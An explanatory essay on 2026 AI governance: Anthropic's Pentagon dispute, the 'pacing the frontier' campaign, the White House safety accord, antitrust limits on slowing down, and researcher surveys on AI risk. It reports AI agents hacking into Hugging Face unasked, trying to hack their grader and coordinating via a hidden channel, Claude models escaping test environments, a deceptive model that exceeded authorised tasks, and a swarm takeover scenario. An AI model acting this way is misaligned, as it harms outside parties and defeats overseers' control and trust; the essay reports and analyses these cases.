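The government's argument is weaker when people have reason to fear the government. For years the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Officials believed this was lawful and a secret court approved it, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. Until then, a supplier that had promised to allow all lawful uses would have had to take the government's word that the programme was lawful. Voters can't punish officials for a programme that is kept secret from them. The argument that elected authorities should decide also supports letting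 Congress set the limits at least as much as it supports letting Hegseth set them, and Congress had not voted on either of the disputed uses.

Even if the government is right about military policy, its argument justifies only ending the contract. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The power that the D.C. majority recognised goes beyond ending a contract, and it will pass to later defense secretaries of either party. People who trust Hegseth with that power may not want a Democratic successor to use it against SpaceX.

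Anthropic's refusal of the new terms protected very few people, because the Pentagon had other models it could use. Their contract also depended on Anthropic trusting the military, since the company could not see what the military was doing with Claude. A legal limit on surveillance would apply whichever model the government used.

### What the refusal says about Anthropic's motives

Anthropic refused after Hegseth had told it what he would do, so it knowingly accepted a large commercial risk. It estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. The actual loss was probably much smaller than the estimate, because Anthropic was trying to persuade a judge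 that it had suffered serious harm, and Lin suspended the measures within a month. The publicity also helped Anthropic, as Claude went to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend. But Amodei couldn't have counted on a friendly judge or a surge of new users when he refused, which makes a purely commercial motive unlikely.

Anthropic's behaviour mostly doesn't fit Hegseth's explanation that it wanted power over the military. The company had dropped most of its restrictions, and Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" once they were reliable. It also offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, which a company seeking a hold over the Pentagon would be unlikely to do.

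Anthropic may also have been thinking of its employees, many of whom joined because of its promises about safety and might have left if it had given in. In the leaked memo, Amodei gave his staff much the same account of the red lines as he gave the public. This is only moderate evidence that he was sincere, since a chief executive who writes to the whole company must expect a leak. The memo also shows how angry he was with OpenAI.

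The dispute is weaker evidence about Altman's motives. He would probably have signed the contract whether he believed that elected governments should make these decisions or wanted the work that a competitor had just lost.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic would give up for its limits. Losing a few billion dollars would have hurt a company of its size without threatening its survival. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable, and that objection will weaken as models improve. Anthropic would then have to decide whether to let a reliable Claude choose targets for a government the company did not trust.

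## The September 2026 call to slow down and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, less than seven months after refusing the Pentagon's terms, Dario Amodei asked for government help in slowing down the AI industry. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed with him by that evening. On 29 September, Amodei, Musk and the leaders of four other companies signed a safety accord at the White House that did not limit the speed of AI development.

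### The summer before the essay

Employees had raised the idea before their chief executives did. In late July, staff at the AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,300 people signed it, from every American frontier company, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self improvement*. The signatories wanted the government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", because society "may need the option to buy time", a line the blogger Manton Reece (2026) quoted at the time. They were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter from their official accounts, which required very little of them.

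Some people assumed that the signatories wanted regulatory capture or were advertising their employers' products. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he simply agreed with the statement and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. His word about his acquaintances is modest evidence, but it is also hard to say whether a selfish employee would have signed. A slowdown could lower the value of their shares by delaying new products, or raise it by protecting the leading companies from competitors.

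The alarm grew after a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training, and that the company discovered this only after the attack.

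The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Other developers had similar but less serious incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

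### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had persuaded him to call for a slowdown. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. He thought that this recursive self-improvement, if unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

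The other was the attack on Hugging Face. By his account, the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue goals nobody gave them, but much weaker evidence for his timetable, which depends on how fast agents' abilities grow.

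Amodei used "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or hack, and he compared studying their dangers then to studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

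People who wanted a pause in 2023 can reasonably reply that, even if there was little to learn from the models of the time, governments and companies could have spent the next three years working out how to slow down together. Amodei now needed them to work that out in a hurry.

His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give a team of outside assessors continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the way it trained models as well as the finished products. Amodei named the testing group METR as an example.
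2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". They would need government support where the law stood in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, and find ways to verify them.

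ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, and Amodei asked governments to require other companies to do the same. The rest of the plan was not binding on anyone. Embedded evaluators don't slow a company down, and Anthropic had not promised a pace that they could check and report to the public.

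Amodei described several possible agreements with China, of increasing difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI that can build better versions of itself. He compared this to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. Satellites could count missile silos but can't see what a data center is training, and Amodei acknowledged that verification would be difficult.

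### The endorsements and the dissent

The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the responses. Musk quoted the essay an hour later and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction "correct for meeting this critical moment", though he said the details still needed work.

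The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. That could explain the timing of the endorsements, but it explains the views themselves less convincingly, since Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all warned about AI long before this election.

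Only Altman offered anything specific. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. In comments quoted by ABC News, he took pacing to mean that progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and preparing safety arguments slow development. He thought the tradeoff well worth it and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

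Mark Zuckerberg disagreed within days. He said each company is responsible for making its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) quotes his argument that people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask, so laboratories have "a strong natural incentive" to get this right, and that the threat of being sued adds to this incentive. He also said Meta had delayed its own Muse model for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). If safety was the reason, the delay supports his claim that a company can slow down without an agreement.

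Zuckerberg's argument works best for harm to a company's own customers, who can take their money elsewhere. But the incident that alarmed Amodei harmed Hugging Face during an OpenAI test that involved no customers. A lawsuit could make OpenAI pay for that sort of damage, but no company could pay for damage on the scale Amodei feared.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had gone further than Zuckerberg and said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in the AI race, so a slowdown would probably hurt its business. Huang's interest in the outcome is at least as obvious as that of the companies asking to slow down.

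### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Anthropic may slow down on its own, because that is an ordinary business decision. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree to improve their products more slowly, their customers get worse products than competition would have given them, which is the kind of harm the law exists to prevent.

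Judges condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They assess others under the "rule of reason", weighing the damage to competition against the benefits. But usually only benefits to competition count, and a lower risk of disaster is not one of them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its members should not bid against one another on price because cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings.

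By 20 September, plaintiffs had filed a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, pointed out that their argument about competition was much the same as the one Zuckerberg had given for staying out. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and four executives publicly praising the same essay hardly amounts to one. Still, the suit gives the companies' lawyers a good reason to keep the executives out of private meetings about the speed of AI development.

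AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to make agreements with one another (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

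The two requests are compatible. A law that limited everybody's pace would make a private agreement unnecessary, but a company that expected to wait years for such a law might want an agreement in the meantime. The objection to an exemption applies even if everyone involved is sincere. Without supervision, the largest companies could jointly decide how quickly their products improved, and honest people would struggle to keep their commercial interests out of that decision.

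The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about this in November. Most contributors to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. For example, the Justice Department can state in a business review letter whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited the engineers' case and didn't want officials to start trading competition against other social goals. A third thought it would be best for the government to regulate AI directly.

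The companies may have more freedom to cooperate than the argument over an antitrust exemption suggests. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, makes that case in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, and Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before working on safety. Competitors can probably share test methods and warn one another about incidents without much legal risk. An agreed speed limit carries far more legal risk, and it is the only part of Amodei's second step that would directly slow anyone down.

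### Sacks's dare

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, answered the essay late on the evening it came out. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier AI development without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

It is fair to ask people who say they want to slow down why they haven't, but a company that slows down alone can't make its rivals wait. Sincere and insincere chief executives might well both refuse on those grounds, so Sacks's test can't tell them apart if the only choices are a full slowdown and none at all.

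Outsiders can learn more from a sacrifice that stops short of giving up Anthropic's whole lead. The company could have published a limit on how quickly it would increase its own computing power, or promised to match any competitor's delay. Amodei could also point to the four months Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public, but that was before he asked the industry to slow down.

### Karpf's objection and the independence of METR

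Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that this isn't enough. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He adds that all of the proposals would benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they interfered with its plans. He says Amodei wants the government to require the testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf would prefer existing agencies to enforce the law more strictly and hold companies liable for the harm they cause, as Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, has suggested.

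Karpf is particularly doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can punish the bank. He expects that evaluators without that backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved misleading accounts for the energy company Enron, which paid it very well.

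Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at about $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn that much, their money may come from donors who have also invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth of that while working beside Anthropic's staff on the same problems, many will eventually apply to join the company. Anyone hoping for a job there has a reason not to write a damning report.

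Karpf overstates how far Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. Amodei wanted governments to require embedded evaluators and to support limits on pace. But the weak rules on evaluators in the draft bill that leaked from Anthropic a few weeks later gave Karpf good grounds for suspicion.

Amodei named METR, so it is the obvious test of the idea. The blogger SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, is understaffed and "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". METR has long said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and free computing. That policy addresses the comparison with Arthur Andersen fairly well, but not the concerns about staffing, authority or evaluators who later want a job at Anthropic.

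In August METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which was awkward for OpenAI, a company whose cooperation METR needs. Amodei linked to the investigation for his description of the swarm. OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack quiet, because the victim was another company. A harder test for METR would be a problem that nobody outside Anthropic knew about. METR could threaten to leave and explain why, which would embarrass Anthropic, but it couldn't force Anthropic to change anything.

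Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, rejects the assumption that companies or governments should control the pace of AI development. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both. That would address Karpf's worry about self-interest, though someone would still have to enforce the assembly's decisions on companies and governments.

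### Would China catch up?

Sacks and other investors also argued that if American companies slowed down, less worried competitors in China would overtake them. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

Amodei largely accepted this. He wrote that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China's allows, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Anthropic had already argued, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, that democracies must stay in front, that they had a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task was to avoid squandering it. Amodei also wants to keep American restrictions on selling chips to China, because a bigger lead would leave more time for caution.

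He hoped for an extra year or two, but by his own figures the best Chinese models were only some months behind the American ones. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, the United States could delay for only a few months before losing its lead. To get more time, it would have to widen that lead or persuade China to slow down too. Each makes the other harder, since China is unlikely to welcome an agreement with a country that is trying to deprive it of chips.

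Amodei answers that slowing down "from 'extremely fast' to 'only somewhat fast'" gives up little strategic advantage and could make everyone much safer. This argument is most persuasive if the United States and China both fear losing control of their own systems, because each would then benefit from its own caution as well as the other's. Soon afterward, around a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline, though it can't slow AI development.

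### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which consists of one page of text and one page of signatures. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI the same day Altman announced new products at the company's developer conference.

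According to Mascellino, the accord says that a company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, with attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats. The company should also make sure its models don't get into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
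3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. The accord created no legal duty, though it states that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president, JD Vance, spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

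| | Amodei's essay, 12 September | The accord, 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Evaluators inside the company, with continuing access like an employee's | An independent auditor or evaluator, with no set level of access |
| Speed | Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | No limit |
| Work between companies | Common safety standards, with government support | Regular meetings on standards and good practice |
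| Legal force | Voluntary for Anthropic, with a request that governments bind the others | None, though a law may follow later |

The accord did not limit the speed of AI development, which explains how Zuckerberg could sign it two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown. He told reporters that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and needed to show the public that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei called the accord "a start".

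Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and he credited Trump. Two weeks earlier, he had told Anthropic and OpenAI that only a voluntary slowdown would prove their good faith. The accord they signed was voluntary but did not slow any company down, and he was satisfied with it. His real objection seems to have been to regulation, rather than to the companies' not sacrificing anything.

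The board committee is a safeguard only if its members can defy the chief executive, which is doubtful at Meta. The internal team has a similar weakness. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI had people who spotted the danger but no one who could make the executives listen. The accord has no penalties, so it doesn't give anyone that power.

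Companies that used the regular meetings to agree on a slower pace could still be sued, because a president's approval doesn't exempt competitors from antitrust law.

### Amodei's five principles and OpenAI's plan

In November Amodei published a second essay, this time about what Congress should do. Amodei proposed that federal legislation should have five elements:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
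2. They must test the models and submit to audits.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Companies and governments must pace the frontier of AI more generally.

California's SB 53 already contains some of the risk assessment rules, and all three proposals before Congress in December deal with testing. The speed limits were a much bigger request, because a company whose AI does more and more of its research would have to skip some of that research, or at least do it more slowly. Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act contains anything similar.

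Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken several "first steps" towards following the framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. Nine months earlier, the company had withdrawn its promise to pause. His careful wording expresses only a hope, so Anthropic could abandon the steps without breaking a commitment.

OpenAI had separately reached a similar position. It published a blueprint for federal regulation on 2 June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders, according to Fatima Faisal Khan's commentary *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A few days before Amodei's first essay, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements. He listed common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, rules for reporting incidents and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He said OpenAI would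 work with other laboratories with or without government support.

The two plans differ most on self-improvement. Amodei wanted a law to prevent full self-improvement, while Lehane wanted the industry to measure how close it was to achieving this. But Lehane also promised that OpenAI would press for international rules on "determining when and how development should slow or stop", even if those rules held back its own models. Amodei was not willing to go as far as stopping. Lehane's post shows that OpenAI did not simply copy the idea of pacing from its rival on 12 September, although *Pacing the Frontier* had appeared six weeks earlier and both companies had endorsed it.

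### Did anything slow down?

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, so it kept the one promise that took effect in September. It was too early to tell whether the evaluators would publish anything unwelcome.

OpenAI gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's report of the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who is in charge of safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

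This was a real sacrifice, and OpenAI made it without an antitrust exemption or a new law. But it is also what one would expect from Zuckerberg's argument, because few customers want a deceptive assistant that exceeds its instructions. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI's safety tests could stop a release, but it does not show that the company had accepted a slower pace for the sake of anyone except its customers.

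The delay was also short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The extra work may have helped, because this model cheated in only 0.8% of runs in tests by the security start-up Gray Swan, the lowest rate of any model on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). But it was also extremely capable. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed it.

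Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. That may well be true, but companies can delay releases without slowing progress. Amodei was most worried about AI building the next generation of AI, which happens inside the companies and may involve models the public can't use.

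The two companies had opposite plans for going public. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He later said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". The explanation is plausible, because staying private spares OpenAI the pressure of quarterly results. But OpenAI was also making heavy losses, which is an ordinary reason to postpone a share sale. It was still raising money to grow, and Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

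Anthropic went ahead in November with the largest share sale on record. Karpf was right that Amodei would not delay it. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies have a legal duty to disclose serious risks, so the warning is weak evidence of what its leaders believe. The founders' special share protects them from impatient investors, which answers part of the worry about going public. But Anthropic still needs the money mostly for computing power, which makes models improve faster.

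The best public measure of the underlying pace is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. METR calculated from this record, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This supports Amodei's claim that progress had sped up, though it puts the change several months earlier than he did. OpenAI added that AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

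None of these figures shows a slowdown, but most of the data come from before September, and companies had probably already started work on the November models by then. Less than three months is too short to tell whether the September statements changed how the laboratories train their models. By early December, one model had missed its release date and the frontier was still advancing very fast.

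More time may not settle the question either. Altman defined pacing as being "slower than it otherwise could be", and outsiders don't know how fast OpenAI could have gone. A company could double its rate of progress and still say truthfully that it had held back. To check the claim, someone would need to compare what the company did with its plans from before September, including how much computing power to use, when to start each training run and how much research to hand over to AI.

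Embedded evaluators could make that comparison if the companies showed them the plans and let them publish the result. They could also examine models the public never sees. This would be a fairly easy way for the companies to answer Sacks, because it requires no exemption or law. Each company would have to put its intended pace in writing and let the evaluators report when it went faster.

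## Whether the founders' motives can be known, and how a race affects sincere people

The leaders of the AI companies stand to gain from much of what they say about AI, but that doesn't make it false. A roofer who reports a leak wants the job, but the owner can check the ceiling. The roofer's interest matters if the owner can't check, and it matters even more if the roofer asks for a key to the house and permission to do whatever work seems necessary.

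Outsiders can at least partly check the claim that AI is dangerous. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, the British government tests models for hacking ability, and scientists with no stake in the companies debate the theory. The case for the danger would be about as strong if Altman and Amodei had never mentioned it. Outsiders depend on their word mainly for things only their staff have seen, such as the behaviour of unreleased models.

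A company's claim that its model is safe requires trust, because the company holds most of the evidence and makes money if people believe it. For weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public had only Google's word that it had tested the model properly. People can reasonably discount a company's reassurances about its own product and give more weight to admissions against its own interest, such as OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of its standards.

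Founders who say "We should be the ones to build it" are asking to be trusted to use their own judgment. Nobody can test their claim in advance, because it depends on how a few people will behave for years, under pressure and with a great deal of power. Their motives matter, as do their competence and whether anyone can remove them. Showing that AI is dangerous does not support the claim, and only means that choosing the wrong people would do more harm.

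### Scott Alexander's case

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the cynical explanations for the companies' warnings are plainly false. He gives three reasons: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the leaders were worried before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander helped Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, write a widely read forecast of how AI could go wrong, so he is not a disinterested observer, but most of his evidence is public.

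Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio both became full-time campaigners on AI risk in 2023. Alexander writes that neither had ties to a major AI company, which is misleading about Hinton, who worked at Google. But Hinton resigned in order to speak out, which is still useful evidence of his sincerity. LeCun is not worried, but he now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because of Anthropic's share price has equal reason to suspect LeCun's reassurances.

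The accusers have interests too. Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the story that AI safety is a "psyop", and that they have their own reasons for wanting AI unregulated. Johnston is not neutral either, since he runs The Midas Project, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are also working to spread the warnings, so there is money on both sides.

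Alexander's evidence about the leaders' early views is strongest for Amodei. Alexander points to a 62-page record of a debate on 27 October 2013 about how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. The participants included Amodei, who then had no job in the technology industry, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that such an AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky's research institute put the record online a few months later. The debate took place seven years before Anthropic existed, so Amodei can't have been advertising the company. It is weaker evidence of how likely he thought a disaster was, because people also spend time on risks they consider remote.

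Amodei was more specific in July 2017, while working at OpenAI. He told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He asked about the organisations that would join in later, "Can we make them cooperate as well?" He also hired Page Hedley, whose plan for a coalition of laboratories lost out to Greg Brockman's interest in beating competitors.

The record is less helpful for the others. Musk and Altman also gave warnings before OpenAI existed, but Altman was asking Musk for money at about the same time. Altman's tone changed as the company grew. Shortly before the board fired him in November 2023, he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI did not mention extinction. The models' good behavior may have reassured him, or he may have found that investors and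 regulators preferred a cheerful chief executive. Neither explanation fits the theory that OpenAI sold its products by frightening people, because it was frightening people less by the time it had far more products to sell.

That theory also doesn't easily explain the rest of the industry. If fear were good advertising for AI, Nvidia and Microsoft would have good reason to use it too. But Nvidia's Jensen Huang told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology and compared it to a microwave oven, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella told *WIRED* that he was "not at all worried" about AGI. Warnings have also brought the companies hostile legislative proposals and public anger.

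Alexander goes too far when he calls every such plot dumb. Fear helped Altman recruit researchers in 2015, when OpenAI had no product. A plan can also be sensible at first and backfire later. The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss than the charge of hype, because a company can sincerely want rules and still write them to suit itself, as Anthropic's leaked draft bill showed.

### What AI researchers think

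To show that independent experts share the concern, Alexander cites the 2024 edition of a survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." Seventy-two percent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

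In *FAQ*, Katja Grace explains in detail the methods of the very similar 2023 edition. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could contact who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 answered. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and most respondents received $50. The team randomly gave each person one of three versions of the extinction question. One version covered future AI advances in general, another covered only humans being unable to control advanced AI, and the third covered the next 100 years. Everyone also answered a separate question about how good or bad the long-run results of advanced AI would be.

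The median answer in 2023 was 5% for three of these four questions and 10% for the other. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered the general version, so a minority gave very high numbers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that, depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

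People who fear AI might be keener to answer such a survey, and only 15% of those contacted did. To test for this, Grace looked separately at respondents who had thought "very little" or only "a little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. Very few people dropped out when they reached the extinction questions. Self-selection was much worse among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, who answered a similar question before it began and gave a mean of 50.5%.

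The percentages are harder to interpret. Grace accepts that individual researchers' forecasts are unreliable and change with the wording of the question. A respondent who answered 10% may have meant permanent disempowerment rather than extinction. In another team's experiment, people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower when prompted differently, though Grace notes that nobody seems to have replicated that result. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone an expert on its risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about basic AI safety ideas, which could make them too calm or too worried.

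In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) got a very different impression when they surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people write their own answers. Only 3% named existential risk, slightly fewer than the 3.9% who named the concentration of power. About 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Asked about benefits and risks overall, 87% thought the benefits at least balanced the risks.

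O'Donovan and colleagues criticise Grace's survey for treating researchers as forecasters and for leaving little room for other concerns. Grace replies that O'Donovan's London team used weaker methods and had a response rate of only 4%. The team reports a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who began the survey. It used responses from about 4.3% of the nearly 100,000 people it invited.

The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still be most worried about misinformation, which is already happening. Together they support a weaker version of Alexander's claim. Many researchers outside the companies take the danger seriously, so the leaders did not invent it. But the surveys don't show that these researchers are "just as concerned". Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of an extremely bad outcome is well above the 2023 median, and few researchers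 name extinction as their top concern.

Alexander guesses that the numbers would be higher now. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This fits Alexander's guess, although researchers can want to slow down without expecting extinction.

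### What sincerity leaves open

The better critics concede that the leaders mean what they say. Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, agreed that the warnings from inside the laboratories were not marketing, but added that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them". He argues that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalists, an online community that has been discussing superintelligence since the 2000s. If so, they may be repeating a shared opinion that they didn't reach independently. The 2013 debate fits this complaint as well as it fits Alexander's case, because Amodei was in a room with the community's most famous writer. Karpf's objection doesn't apply to most of the thousands of researchers in Grace's survey, who came from conferences all over the world.

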